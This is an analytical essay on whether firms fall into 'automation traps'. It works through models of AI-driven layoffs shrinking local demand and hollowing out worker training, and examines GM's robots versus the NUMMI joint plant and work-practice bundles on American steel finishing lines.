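In the ten-firm sector, a firm gains 25 from automating whether or not its rivals do. In Banerjee and Wang's *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), the gain depends on whether rivals automate. The "big push" is an older idea from development economics that a factory's wages create customers for other factories, so industrialising may be profitable only if many firms do it together. Banerjee and Wang reverse this idea by modelling layoffs that remove customers.

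The firms are a city's law offices, design studios and accountants, which all already use the same AI model and pay for it by the job. A firm can keep its full team of specialists working with the AI, or let the AI take over part of the team's work. Clients pay more for a job handled by the full team, so the AI fees take a smaller share of the firm's sales. If the fee is $20 either way, and clients pay $100 with the full team and $50 without it, the firm keeps 80 cents of each dollar after the fee with the full team and 60 cents without it. However, the full team's payroll stays the same in good years and bad.

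Suppose a full team costs 30 and automation halves that. Profit is then

with a full team: 0.8 × sales − 30

automated: 0.6 × sales − 15

The team brings in an extra 0.2 × sales and costs an extra 15, so keeping it pays when sales are above 75.

Sales depend on what the other firms do. Let clients from outside the city spend 57 at each firm, and let workers spend 80 percent of their wages on these local services. If every firm keeps its team, sales are 57 + 0.8 × 30 = 81 per firm. If every firm automates, they are 57 + 0.8 × 15 = 69. (The paper's general equation for the size of the market also includes profits that local owners spend. When all the owners live elsewhere, it reduces to this sum.)

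| | All other firms keep teams | All other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per firm | 81 | 69 |
| Profit with a full team | 34.8 | 25.2 |
| Profit if automated | 33.6 | 26.4 |

Either position can last because a firm that switches alone loses 1.2, whether it automates while the others have teams or rebuilds its team while the others stay automated. Yet every firm earns 8.4 less in the automated city than in the city with teams. The tipping point comes when half the firms have teams. Above that, sales exceed 75 and the remaining firms want teams too.

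This model has two outcomes and the ten-firm model has one because here a shrinking market hurts firms with teams more than automated firms. When sales fall from 81 to 69, a firm with a team loses 9.6 and an automated firm loses only 7.2, so other firms' layoffs strengthen a firm's own reason to automate. In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a drop in sales costs both kinds of firm the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A promise to keep workers would fail there because every firm would want to break it. In the city, firms would keep such a promise if they believed that the others would, but it is difficult to get enough of them to switch at once.

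As in an automation trap, a firm in the automated city would earn more in the other position but has no profitable step towards it. Here, though, the obstacle is the size of the market rather than the firm's own history, so a new office opening there would also automate.

### Patience and expectations

Looking ahead made the trap smaller for the single firm with decaying skills, but in the city it adds a different difficulty. Banerjee and Wang let firms reorganise only at random dates, so a manager deciding today has to guess what the market will be like until the firm can next reorganise.

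Suppose that in the example an opportunity to switch comes once every five years on average, switching costs nothing, and firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. When between 17 and 83 percent of firms currently have teams, firms rebuild if they expect others to rebuild and automate if they expect others to automate, and either expectation proves correct. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the range widens to between 10 and 90 percent, because more patient firms give more weight to what others will do later. A city with patient firms can therefore move out of automation, but it can also move into it even when most firms still have teams and would profit from keeping them at today's sales.

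The trap in the example also exists only under fairly narrow conditions. With the other numbers unchanged, both outcomes are possible only if AI can replace between 47 and 54 percent of the payroll. Below that range every firm keeps its team, and above it every firm automates. If displaced workers quickly replaced half their lost earnings and spent that money locally as before, sales in the automated city would rise to 75 and the trap would disappear.

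Falling wages would have a similar effect. Suppose general automation lowers specialists' pay by 10 percent. Sales then drop to 67.8, but restoring a team costs only 13.5 and brings in 13.56, so the first firm to rebuild makes a small profit and others follow. Banerjee and Wang prove that two outcomes can remain possible with some wage flexibility and re-employment, but that both factors narrow the range in which this happens.

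In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, owners' spending reduces the excess. In the city, local ownership would keep the saved payroll nearby as dividends, but it can also widen the range with two outcomes. Automated firms pay more of each sales dollar to an AI supplier elsewhere, and local owners would otherwise have spent much of that money in the city. If residents owned all the firms and sales with full teams were still 81, the range would run from 37 to 54 percent of the payroll.

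### Who trains the next managers

Firms also share a labour market, and a firm that automates its junior work stops producing experienced people whom other firms might hire. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, model an industry with this effect. Everyone starts as a worker and gains skill at a rate proportional to the range of tasks that workers, rather than machines, perform. Each person eventually becomes a manager permanently. Managers create new tasks, which workers or machines carry out.

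Each firm ignores its effect on how fast people learn, because the skills they gain are useful throughout the industry and other firms will get most of the benefit. Becker's solution, in which workers accept lower pay in return for training, does not work here because how much a person learns depends on the whole range of tasks left to people, and one worker's pay cut is too small to change that range.

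When the industry offers little scope for learning, the model has only one long-run outcome. When it offers a lot, outcomes with automation come in pairs. In one outcome of each pair, people learn quickly and are reluctant to give up learning for management, so firms have to pay managers a large premium, while the wage for a given amount of worker skill is low. Low wages make automation less attractive, so many tasks remain for people to learn from. In the other outcome, people learn slowly and become managers early, worker wages are higher, firms automate more, and few tasks remain. At the extreme, machines do all the tasks and nobody learns anything, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a human-capital trap.

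Cheaper technology widens the gap between the fast-learning and slow-learning economies. In the fast-learning economy, it helps skilled managers create new tasks. These tasks give beginners more to learn from, so more of them become skilled managers. The slow-learning economy has few skilled managers to use the technology this way, so there the technology mainly takes over beginners' tasks.

Putting invented parameters into the paper's simplified equations gives an idea of the size of this effect. At first, people learn at 84 percent of the model's maximum rate in one economy and at 27 percent in the other. After the technology becomes 5 percent cheaper, the rates are 88 and 13 percent. After its price falls another 5 percent, they are 91 percent and zero. Both paths are possible under identical conditions, so prices and technology do not determine which one an economy takes.

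The simplified equations leave out the technology's help to managers, so in this example only wages make the two economies diverge. Afrouzi and colleagues report that numerical examples of the full model, which includes that help, also have paired positions that respond in opposite ways.

Profits are nearly the same in both positions, but newcomers to the labour market can expect clearly better lives in the fast-learning one, even though their first wages are lower for a given skill. Firms therefore have little to gain from moving to the fast-learning position. The result is social under-investment, and workers bear almost all of the loss. The model also leaves out the kind of work redesign that the adjusters' office might choose. It assumes that either a person or a machine performs each existing task, so no beginner can learn by working with AI or correcting it. If people can learn that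 way, automating entry-level tasks harms skills less than the model implies.

### What developers choose to build

The models so far take the technology as given, and firms choose only how to use it. But developers have reason to build what customers already buy. If most customers want to cut payroll, tools for cutting payroll bring in the most revenue and improve fastest, which makes cutting payroll more attractive to the next customer. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, citing earlier work by Acemoglu and Restrepo, mention that this could worsen the problem they study, but they do not model it.

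The city example suggests how strong the effect might be. Suppose better tools raise the automated firm's share of each sales dollar from 60 to 62 cents, while firms with teams still keep 80. A team is then more profitable only when sales exceed 83, and even a city full of teams generates only 81. All the firms automate, and their profit falls from 34.8 to 27.8, even though the only change is a better tool. If the improvement instead raised the share of firms with teams from 80 to 82 cents, a team would be more profitable at any sales above 68. Firms in a fully automated city, with sales of 69, would start to rebuild teams. When firms are near the tipping point, a small difference in which tools developers improve can therefore decide the outcome.

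In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) think that AI research already focuses too much on replacing people, partly for economic reasons and partly because of computer science's culture. One of their examples is training data. Public software repositories record the steps programmers took to reach a result, and AI coding tools can work in the same steps. Law and medicine have no comparable public record. A system trained only on finished work tends to deliver finished work, which a professional can accept or reject but cannot easily help produce.

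They imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding tools produced finished programs that no engineer could read. They think such tools would replace engineers instead of making them more capable. A firm that wants adjusters to question a draft faces a similar problem if no product on sale shows how it reached its conclusion.

Companies are now collecting step-by-step records of other kinds of work, often to automate it. Unger and Narayanan note that the same records could support tools built for collaboration. They also see a small but growing number of businesses turning to such tools after disappointing attempts at automation. If that continues, customer demand would lead developers towards collaboration, just as it now leads them towards automation.

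### Does the lost spending come back?

The most obvious objection to the demand models is that the money a firm saves on wages goes to owners and AI suppliers, who spend it on something else. The illustration above also assumes that workers spend half their income in one sector, which is a lot. Loss adjusters, for example, spend their wages on things like groceries and furniture and rarely buy damage reports.

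Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that having several sectors makes matters worse, because layoffs in one sector reduce spending on the output of every sector, and these losses reinforce one another. They add that owners spend a smaller part of each extra dollar than workers do, and spend it on luxuries and financial assets, while a mass-market firm cannot quickly become a luxury brand. This is a good argument that mass-market firms would suffer, but a weaker one about the economy as a whole, where the makers of luxuries would gain. The same reservation applies to Banerjee and Wang, whose measure of welfare covers the city's workers and the owners of its service firms but leaves out the AI supplier and the places where the supplier spends its revenue.

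Falling prices also weaken the claim that over-automation is pure waste. In the basic model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, automated firms produce as much as before, and the price drops until everything sells. The 50 of lost sales in the ten-firm example therefore comes from a lower price for the same goods, and people who kept their incomes get more for their money. The paper's measure of the loss adds up profits and wages in money, so it leaves out this gain. The June version acknowledges this for AI that raises output, where the measure "understates the real consumption gains", but the same problem applies to the basic model. In the city model, by contrast, competitors who sell generic AI output fix the price of a given quality of service, so weaker demand means fewer completed jobs.

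If income moves from workers to owners who save more of it, a central bank could also lower interest rates until others borrow and spend the extra savings. The June version of *The AI Layoff Trap* accepts that where this works smoothly, demand is transferred rather than lost, and standard theory gives no reason to tax automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say demand would be lost if interest rates were already close to zero or if displaced workers could not borrow against their future earnings.

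Their argument would hold if interest rates were near zero, because the central bank would then have little room to cut them. The borrowing condition helps less. It explains why displaced workers suffer, but the model is about firms losing sales, and total sales need not fall if other people spend more. Banerjee and Wang partly avoid the objection by studying a region that shares its interest rate with the rest of the country. A central bank will not cut rates for one city, though it might if the same thing happened in most cities.

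### Which assumptions have evidence behind them

Research from before the current AI boom supports two assumptions of the demand models. A 1993 study by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found large earnings losses that continued long after a layoff, and several studies find that richer households spend less of an additional dollar than poorer ones. We still don't know how quickly people displaced by AI will recover their incomes, and in the city example the speed of recovery alone determines whether a trap exists.

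Banerjee and Wang base their assumption that human teams earn a better margin on a field experiment in which clients relied more on a service, and got more value from it, when a specialist worked alongside the AI. This makes a higher price plausible, but their model also requires the price to rise by proportionally more than the AI fees, which the experiment does not establish. The figures that matter most, such as the share of wages that returns to the affected firms as sales, are illustrative in one paper and unspecified in the other.

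Employment data give the learning model some support. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reviews payroll records from 2021 to 2026 for occupations exposed to AI, including customer service. Young workers were affected first, while employment of older workers in the same occupations stayed fairly stable or grew. This fits the model's assumption that AI replaces beginners' tasks first.

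Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was not released until that November, so something else probably contributed to the early decline. Employment figures cannot show whether the beginners who still have jobs learn more slowly, or whether two industries with the same technology could settle into different positions.

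Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a test of their model. Cost-cutting technology normally raises profits, so mass layoffs together with falling profits across a competitive industry would be hard to explain without lost demand. They suggest looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, but say layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough for the effect to show.

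## General Motors and its joint plant with Toyota

In the 1980s General Motors (GM) invested in both automation and work redesign. It spent billions of dollars on robots, and it opened a plant with Toyota in Fremont, California. Toyota organised the work there, but most of the workers came from a GM factory that had closed on the same site. The joint plant soon made better cars with less labour than GM's other plants. Although GM co-owned the plant and could study it freely, it took about twenty years to copy it.

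### Robots in Detroit, ordinary machines in Fremont

GM lost $763 million in 1980, only the second losing year in its history. Its chief executive, Roger Smith, returned from a visit to a Toyota factory convinced that GM had to automate, according to Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*. In 1982 the company announced a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, with 4,000 robots. *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, a Tuck School of Business teaching case, puts GM's spending on new technology and automation at $6 billion in 1983, $9 billion in 1984 and $10 billion in 1985. Smith saw high labour costs as GM's main problem and expected robots to cut them.

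The $45 billion often given as the programme's total covers more than robots. GM's finance chief used the figure in 1986 for everything the company had spent on its car business since 1980. He added that the $34.7 billion GM planned to spend over the next few years would have bought both Toyota and Nissan.

GM's automation produced poor results. Its Hamtramck plant in Detroit opened in 1985 with 260 robots and cost $500 million, according to *GM's Plants*, a University of Texas project based on press reports. The companion page, *Results*, describes how some robots smashed cars or sprayed paint everywhere, and how the monitoring computers produced more data than anyone had time to read. According to GM's internal reports, the Japanese cost advantage was the same in 1985 as it had been four years earlier. Robert Lutz, who was an executive at several carmakers, told the Tuck School of Business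 that GM had removed assembly workers but then needed technicians, who cost more, and machines that paid off only when they ran at full capacity.

The joint plant, New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), built its first car in December 1984. Each partner put in $100 million, with GM contributing a factory it had closed in 1982. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) drew on interviews with NUMMI's managers, workers and union officials. When the old factory closed, absenteeism was about 25 percent and the workers had more than 700 unresolved grievances. About 85 percent of NUMMI's workers, including the entire union leadership, had worked there. A senior GM manager at NUMMI estimated that the plant was 10 to 20 percent less automated than a typical GM plant for compact cars. Within two years, NUMMI was the most productive car assembly plant in the United States, and absenteeism had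 fallen to about 3 percent.

### What changed on the line

On a GM line in the 1960s and 1970s, a worker repeated one small task every 60 seconds. Engineers designed the work, and inspectors looked for faults once the car was finished. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) contrasts this with Toyota, where each worker learned six to eight jobs and shared responsibility for quality. A Toyota worker who noticed a fault pulled a cord to call for help, and pulled it again to stop the line if nobody could fix the problem in time.

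NUMMI replaced more than 80 classes of production job with one, so that people could move between tasks, and divided its workers into about 350 teams of five to seven, each with a leader. It had no industrial engineers. The teams wrote their own work methods, which 82 engineers had done at the old factory. Everybody on a task still had to follow the same sequence of movements, down to the second, until the team agreed on a better one. Adler found wide agreement that people worked harder than before.

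Over 70 percent of workers made suggestions each year, with an average of about six per employee. The rewards were small and favoured savings in materials over savings in labour. An idea that saved $50,000 a year in materials earned about $1,100, while one that saved as much by making a job unnecessary earned about $70.

NUMMI's contract with the United Auto Workers (UAW) ruled out layoffs unless the company's long-term survival was at stake. Before any layoff, NUMMI had to take steps such as cutting managers' pay and bringing outside work back in-house. In return, the workers gave up a GM scheme that paid long-serving employees close to full wages after a layoff. The no-layoff promise soon cost NUMMI money. Weak sales in 1987 forced it to slow the line from one car every 54 seconds to one every 78, and the slowdowns that year left it with 264 more workers than it needed. It assigned 100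 to improvement projects and the next model, and rotated the whole workforce through the other 164 places so that each worker received 128 hours of training.

These practices depended on one another. MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing*, start from the small stocks of spare parts in Toyota's system. NUMMI held about two days' worth, whereas GM had designed its plants to hold several weeks' worth. Large stocks let workers replace a bad part without finding out what went wrong. When stocks are small, the fault soon stops production, so a plant that cuts its stocks and changes nothing else will stop more often. Workers must be able to trace the cause of a fault. Rotation and training give them the knowledge to do so, and the cord lets them act on it. But without job security, workers stop suggesting quicker methods,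 because these may eliminate a colleague's job.

This also makes a gradual switch risky. MacDuffie and Krafcik observed that half-converted plants tend to go back to spare stocks and separate inspectors at the first production crisis.

### Hours and defects

John Krafcik, who had been a quality engineer at NUMMI, compared it with two GM plants and with Takaoka, the Toyota plant in Japan on which NUMMI was modelled. The table gives his results as Adler reports them. (Adler's corrected total for Fremont is an arithmetic slip, so the 29.1 here is the sum of its two parts.)

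| | GM Framingham | GM Fremont, 1978 | NUMMI, 1986 | Toyota Takaoka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per car | 40.7 | 43.1 | 20.8 | 18.0 |
| Hours per car, corrected | 30.8 | 29.1 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Reliability rating (higher is better) | 2.1–3.0 | 2.6–3.0 | 3.6–3.8 | 3.8–4.0 |

The correction accounts for differences in car size, options, number of welds, welding robots and rest breaks. It removes more than half of the gap between the old Fremont factory and NUMMI, leaving a saving of one third. *Faster, Better, Cheaper in the History of Manufacturing* reports that NUMMI built almost twice as many cars with the same labour force, but part of that gain came from building a simpler car. The reliability ratings come from a consumer magazine. On another measure, buyers reported 117 problems per 100 NUMMI cars in 1989, against an industry average of 151.

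The car's design may explain still more, since NUMMI's Chevrolet Nova was a renamed Toyota Corolla and Toyota was known for designs that are easy to assemble. Adler argues that the design cannot explain everything, because NUMMI performed almost as well as Takaoka. But Takaoka also built the Corolla, so an easy design would have helped both plants. The comparison is better evidence that an American workforce, on average ten years older than Takaoka's, could run Toyota's system almost as well.

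MacDuffie and Krafcik dealt with this by comparing many cars and plants. They surveyed assembly plants around the world and analysed 62 that made ordinary rather than luxury cars. They scored each plant on how little spare stock and repair space it kept, and on its use of teams, job rotation, worker suggestions, training and similar practices. They called plants that scored above average "lean" and the rest "mass production", then split both groups by the share of production steps that machines performed.

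| | Hours per car | Defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Mass production, little automation | 41 | 104 |
| Mass production, much automation | 30 | 79 |
| Lean, little automation | 35 | 73 |
| Lean, much automation | 22 | 49 |

The basic result held after accounting for the age of the design, the size of the plant and the variety of models. MacDuffie and Krafcik conclude that automation contributes most in a lean plant, but their averages support this only weakly. Automation is associated with 11 fewer hours per car in mass production plants (27 percent) and 13 fewer in lean ones (37 percent), and with about 25 fewer defects in both. The difference is larger in percentage terms, but the comparison relies on very few lean plants with little automation. There is clearer evidence that robots and reorganisation are each associated with better results. In *Human Resource Bundles and Manufacturing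 Performance*, MacDuffie (1995) found stronger support for complementarity among the work practices, which predicted performance better as a bundle than individually.

All these comparisons are between different plants at one moment, so the differences may reflect well-run companies doing everything better. The comparisons also suggest that GM's robots could have been useful. Even among traditional plants, those with moderate automation were more productive than those with little. Lean production seemed necessary only for further gains from high automation.

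### Promises that workers and suppliers had to believe

GM at first misunderstood the Fremont plant. A vice president ordered one manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make his own plant look the same. Others at GM understood it better. Lean Blog's *Inside the 1987 NUMMI Management Practices Executive Summary* (2026) describes a confidential 35-page report that a GM study team finished in January 1987. The team attributed NUMMI's success to its management philosophy rather than its tools, and noted that workers had the authority to stop the line. Ignorance therefore cannot fully explain GM's delay after 1987.

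Helper and Henderson explain much of the rest by relational contracts, which are informal promises that no court could enforce. People keep them because they would otherwise lose the other side's cooperation later. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, argue that for such a promise to work, it must be credible, so that people believe it, and clear, so that both sides agree on what it covers. They think a firm could in principle gain credibility at once, but that clarity may take time.

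A written rule is not enough to govern when workers should pull the cord that stops the line. Stopping the line for a popular model could cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit, and nobody can list in advance every fault that justifies it. The supervisor therefore has to trust workers not to pull the cord to get a rest, and workers have to trust the supervisor not to punish honest mistakes. Either side can retaliate if the other breaks that trust, workers by staying away or sabotaging the line and the supervisor by removing the cord.

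An invented example shows when a promise of job security is believable. Suppose workers' suggestions bring a plant $10 million a year as long as nobody loses a job over them. The plant could save $40 million this year by dismissing the people its workers' ideas have made unnecessary, instead of waiting for them to retire, but the suggestions would then stop for good. At a discount rate of 10 percent, future suggestions are worth $100 million, so the plant keeps its promise. If it also has a 20 percent chance of closing each year, they are worth only about $33 million, less than it would save by dismissing people. Workers who expect to be dismissed make no suggestions, and the plant then has nothing to lose by dismissing them. Two plants with the same machines and staff can therefore differ in whether workers make suggestions and the plant keeps its promise, because their workers expect different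 things.

NUMMI made its promise believable by keeping it even when that was expensive. GM often gave workers reason to doubt its promises. In 1984 it asked the union to accept teams and joint problem solving, but a leaked memo then suggested that GM planned to use the new contract to cut jobs. At a parts plant in Trenton, New Jersey, managers invited suggestions and trained workers to chart quality data. The workers sent in many ideas, but nobody was assigned to answer them, and the workers gave up. At some plants that had installed the cord, supervisors shouted at workers who pulled it.

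Suppliers had similar reasons to doubt GM. GM usually bought parts on one-year contracts from as many as six to eight competing firms, while Toyota let a long-term supplier design the part and settled the cost of later changes informally. When GM wanted suppliers to move next to its Buick City complex in Flint, Michigan, it did not assure them of future orders, and they hesitated to pay for the move. In a 1989 survey, suppliers still rated GM more likely than Ford or Chrysler to help them rather than switch to a cheaper rival. After GM lost nearly $5 billion in North America in 1991, a new purchasing chief put every contract up for rebidding, and by 1993 suppliers felt they could not trust the company.

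The supplier surveys are the best evidence for this account because they record what people believed before and after GM changed its behaviour. Most of the evidence on workers is anecdotes and later recollections. Helper and Henderson say they cannot separate the effect of disbelief from that of confusion about what the new promises meant.

### Simpler explanations

Managers may just have made mistakes. The Tuck School of Business blames Smith's fascination with technology and a board that kept approving the money after the first results disappointed. Helper and Henderson reply that Smith won several awards as one of America's best executives, but this is weak evidence because magazines gave him the awards for the strategy that failed. Their better reply is that misjudgement explains the early 1980s more easily than the next two decades. Even so, collecting suggestions and assigning nobody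 to read them is an ordinary management error, and it would have cost a few salaries to fix.

Katz and colleagues (1987) note that many people blamed rigid work rules and hostile labour relations for the industry's low productivity. NUMMI performed well with the same union and largely the same members, but the union accepted the new rules after two years without a plant. At the end of 1983, 40 percent of the workers laid off at Fremont were still unemployed, and those working in other industries earned about 40 percent less. GM could not count on the same terms at plants that were still open. George Nano, NUMMI's union bargaining chairman, accepted that the closure had made workers more receptive, but said they would have gone back to their old ways under the old management. The union explanation overlaps with the one about promises, because unions had less reason to give up protective rules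 when they expected GM to use the change to cut jobs.

Krafcik's corrections show that product mix explains part of NUMMI's low hours, but it doesn't explain why the same managers' methods failed elsewhere. At the Van Nuys plant in Los Angeles, GM introduced parts of NUMMI's system, got much less improvement and soon closed the plant. GM's market position is another possible explanation. While GM faced little competition, it profited from keeping suppliers replaceable, because suppliers it depended on could have bargained for a share of its high profits. Its old methods may have been a sound choice until Japanese competition eroded those profits.

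### Whether GM was in a trap

A firm is in a trap if a better position exists, no step towards it is profitable, and the firm's earlier choices are the reason. NUMMI, the joint plant, is good evidence of better production but not of higher profit. In 1988 it ran at 59 percent of capacity, and in 1991 it had still not broken even, mainly because sales were slow. The plant's Toyota-badged cars sold for over 20 percent more than its nearly identical GM-badged cars. Helper and Henderson cite this as a sign of GM's poor quality and design, but the same workers built both cars, so the premium must mostly reflect reputation. GM would have had to make better cars for years before buyers paid more for them.

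GM could also close some of the gap without Toyota's system. MacDuffie and Pil report in *Performance Findings of the International Assembly Plant Study* that American-owned plants in North America cut their hours per car from 24.9 to 21.7 and their defects per 100 cars from 86 to 63 between 1989 and 1993–94. They attribute many of these gains to streamlining fairly traditional methods. Plants in Japan stayed ahead, at 16.2 hours per car. GM's share of the American market fell from 46 percent in 1980 to 20 percent in 2009, the year it went bankrupt. GM could therefore probably have reached a better position, though nobody has calculated what that would have been worth after the costs of getting there.

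The weakest part of the case for a trap is the claim that GM had no profitable step available. In the 1980s it had plenty of cash, a working example in Fremont and managers who had trained there. It could have answered suggestions, rewarded plant managers for adopting the system and converted one plant at a time. Nobody has shown that these steps would have lost money, so the evidence for that decade fits a correctable mistake better than a trap. GM's position was worse after 1991. It announced that it would close 21 plants and cut 74,000 jobs, which made promises of job security hard to believe, and at the same time its losses used up the money for keeping them. Some of its older plants may have been trapped then, but the company as a whole was not permanently stuck. Managers trained at NUMMI and at Saturn, a car company GM had set up to try new methods, gradually spread the system until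 most plants were using it in the 2000s.

History clearly mattered. NUMMI was close to the comparison that the test calls for, a new firm with the old firm's building, union and workers, but it also had Toyota's car and experience, so its past was not the only difference. The history that held GM back was mostly older than its robots. After decades of hostile relations, workers had learned to hide better methods from managers long before Hamtramck opened. Smith made this worse by telling the union that each wage demand made robots look more practical. The distrust has not disappeared. Ars Technica's *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers* (2026) reports that in 2026 GM installed about 50 robot arms at the Hamtramck plant, now called Factory Zero, while 1,300 workers were laid off. GM says the robots will make the work physically easier, but the union doubts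 it.

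## Steel finishing lines: why older plants kept their old work practices

A firm that copies only some of another firm's work practices, as GM did with NUMMI's, can end up worse off than if it had copied none. Milgrom and Roberts (1994) explain why in *Complementarities and Systems*, an essay on Japanese companies, whose practices often disappointed when firms abroad adopted them one at a time. Suppose a plant can set up teams to solve production problems, pay its workers a group bonus, or do both. The invented numbers below show how each choice changes yearly profit.

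| | No bonus | Group bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No teams | 0 | −1 |
| Teams | −1 | +4 |

Teams alone lose money because meetings use working time and nobody gains by offering an idea. The bonus alone costs money and changes little, since each of the eight workers gets only an eighth of what their effort adds to it. With both, workers have a reason to contribute, and they see in the meetings who is not doing their share. The bonus changes profit by −1 without teams and by +5 with them. A plant that tries one change, sees a loss and cancels it returns to zero.

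The search gets harder as the number of practices grows. With seven practices, each either old or new, there are 128 combinations. A plant that starts with all the old ones and changes one or two at a time will try only 28 of the others.

But a manager who knew the figures in the table would introduce both changes. Even starting teams this year and the bonus next year would cost 1 once and earn 4 every year after. The table alone therefore shows a gap in knowledge rather than an automation trap, because a profitable step exists. Milgrom and Roberts add that firms often cannot change everything at once, so results get worse before the last change is in place, and managers may lose heart and abandon the reform. In a passage that Klein (2012) quotes in *Complementaries in the Age of the App*, they suggest that such changes may need direction from the centre, even if only in broad terms.

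### Comparing lines that do the same job

Researchers who want to find out whether work practices depend on one another need plants that are alike in most other ways. Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1997) chose 36 steel finishing lines owned by 17 American companies for their study, *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity*. A finishing line unrolls a coil of steel, treats the strip, and rolls it up again. Operators weld the end of each coil to the start of the next so the line can run continuously. Most lines have seven or eight operators.

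*Old Dogs and New Tricks* (Ichniowski and Shaw, 1995) uses the same lines to study why so few had changed their work practices. The researchers had visited 45 of the roughly 60 such lines in the United States, spending one to three days at each and interviewing managers, operators and union representatives. They obtained operating data for 36 lines, covering a little more than five years on average.

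The measure of productivity is running time, the percentage of scheduled hours in which the line runs, which averaged 92 percent. A stopped line produces nothing but still incurs costs, and at some lines the fixed costs alone exceeded $5,000 an hour. The comparison adjusts for differences in machinery, line age, incoming steel quality and maintenance levels.

The researchers recorded 26 work practices and found that these came in clusters, which they sorted into four bundles. The table uses descriptive names for the bundles, which the researchers call Systems 4 to 1.

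| Bundle | What it contains | Share of lines, January 1992 | Running time compared with traditional lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | None of the main newer practices | 17% | – |
| Basic | Regular communication with workers; formal teams in which few take part | 42% | +2.4 points |
| Advanced | Most workers in teams; regular training; some other new practices | 31% | +3.6 points |
| Full | All of these, with careful hiring, broad incentive pay, job rotation and job security | 11% | +6.2 points |

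Ichniowski and Shaw used cost data from one line to estimate that each extra percentage point of running time was worth $27,900 a month, after subtracting the cost of the new practices. At that rate, a traditional line that adopted all of the practices would gain about $173,000 a month, or $2.1 million a year.

In a working version of the productivity study, Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1995) report that practices introduced in isolation had no effect on productivity. This fits the payoff table fairly well, because a plant that pays for training or meetings and gets no extra output loses money. Yet Ichniowski and Shaw (1999), in *The Effects of Human Resource Management Systems on Economic Performance*, found that most American plants had one or two parts of the comprehensive set of practices that Japanese lines shared.

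The bundles look less like the payoff table. Each one is associated with more running time than the one before, by 2.4, 1.2 and 2.6 points. A traditional line could apparently move up in three stages instead of all at once and gain at each stage, provided that it introduced several practices each time.

The evidence is also weaker for the last stage. Compared with traditional practices, running time rose by about 2.5 points on lines that moved to the basic bundle during the study and about 3.5 points on lines that moved to the advanced bundle. These lines kept the same equipment and workers, so the gains probably came from the practices. No line moved to the full bundle, so its estimated advantage depends on comparing the four lines that had it with other lines. None of the four was an old line that had run without interruption.

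In other parts of the steel industry, a single practice can raise productivity on its own. *Opportunity Counts*, a later study of steel minimills by Boning, Ichniowski and Shaw, found that group incentive pay raised productivity on average even without teams. Adding teams raised it further, and the two together were worth over $1.4 million a year to a line. A mill that tried the bonus first would have seen a gain and had good reason to continue. Teams helped more on complex lines, presumably because there were more problems to solve.

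### Old machines with new owners

Ichniowski and Shaw divided the lines into three groups by their history. The table shows the percentage of each group with each bundle. A line that changed its practices counts once for every bundle it had.

| | Full | Advanced | Basic | Traditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built after 1983 | 43 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed, then reopened by new owners in the 1980s | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
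| Old and in continuous operation | 0 | 12 | 57 | 31 |

The reopened lines, though few, are the most important evidence that old equipment does not explain the old practices. Sixty percent of them had the advanced or full bundle, compared with 12 percent of continuously operated lines, although the machinery in both groups was typically the same age. The year the current owner started running a line also predicted its practices much better than the year it was built. New owners usually brought in new managers and workers, or rehired only some of the old workforce after careful screening.

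About half the lines changed some practices during the study, but fewer changed enough to move to another bundle. Old lines were more likely to modernise after other steel mills nearby had closed. They were also more likely to change when part of their own plant had closed and the line manager or personnel manager was new. Without such a threat, new managers made no measurable difference, and several told the researchers they favoured the new practices but could not overcome resistance from workers and supervisors.

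A threat of closure can also discourage change, because a plant with two years left has little time to recover the cost. Ichniowski and Shaw heard of both reactions in their interviews. At one old mill that did reform, a manager said it had needed the shutdown of much of the mill, new leaders in both management and the union, and a programme for employee participation.

### What people had to give up

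Ichniowski and Shaw attribute the resistance to "relationship-specific" skills, or skills in working under a particular set of roles and rules. A foreman who has given orders for twenty years has to learn to coach a team, and may suspect that the team will not need him. A maintenance worker with the sole right to use certain tools loses that privilege when jobs rotate. Even if the firm pays for training, employees have to make the effort to learn, and those close to retirement have little time to benefit.

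Long histories had also left workers distrustful. One mill set up Labor-Management Participation Teams, and workers said the initials stood for "Less Manhours Per Ton". Another guaranteed job security in its contract, but workers expected to lose the guarantee when the contract came up for renewal the following spring. Some workers who saw their company's accounts believed it kept a second set. A union official thought it best to begin with "a bunch of eighteen year-olds".

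Lack of information seems to have mattered less. Every new line had chosen the advanced or full bundle, so managers of old lines should have known that these were worth considering. In *Encouraging Teamwork Can Boost Manufacturing Productivity*, Shaw told Stanford's business school that change at long-established mills sometimes came only when the company had hit bottom or a new owner bought the mill.

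All this adds to the cost of switching, which can make it sensible to leave an old line unchanged, as it did for the adjusters' office. A new line needs some set of practices anyway, so its managers should choose the new ones if they offer any gain at all. The two lines may then go on working differently with the same machines, prices and wages, with both sets of managers making the right choice.

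### Whether the old lines were trapped

The steel lines provide unusually good evidence for one part of an automation trap. New lines with similar technology adopted newer practices, so history helps explain why the old lines kept theirs. That history was one of narrow jobs and close supervision rather than of replacing people with machines, but the same reasoning applies. It is less certain that the old lines had no profitable change available, because nobody measured the cost of switching. Ichniowski and Shaw assume that similar lines would gain about equally from the new practices, and infer that those that kept the old ones faced higher costs. They therefore infer the costs from the same persistence that the costs are supposed to explain.

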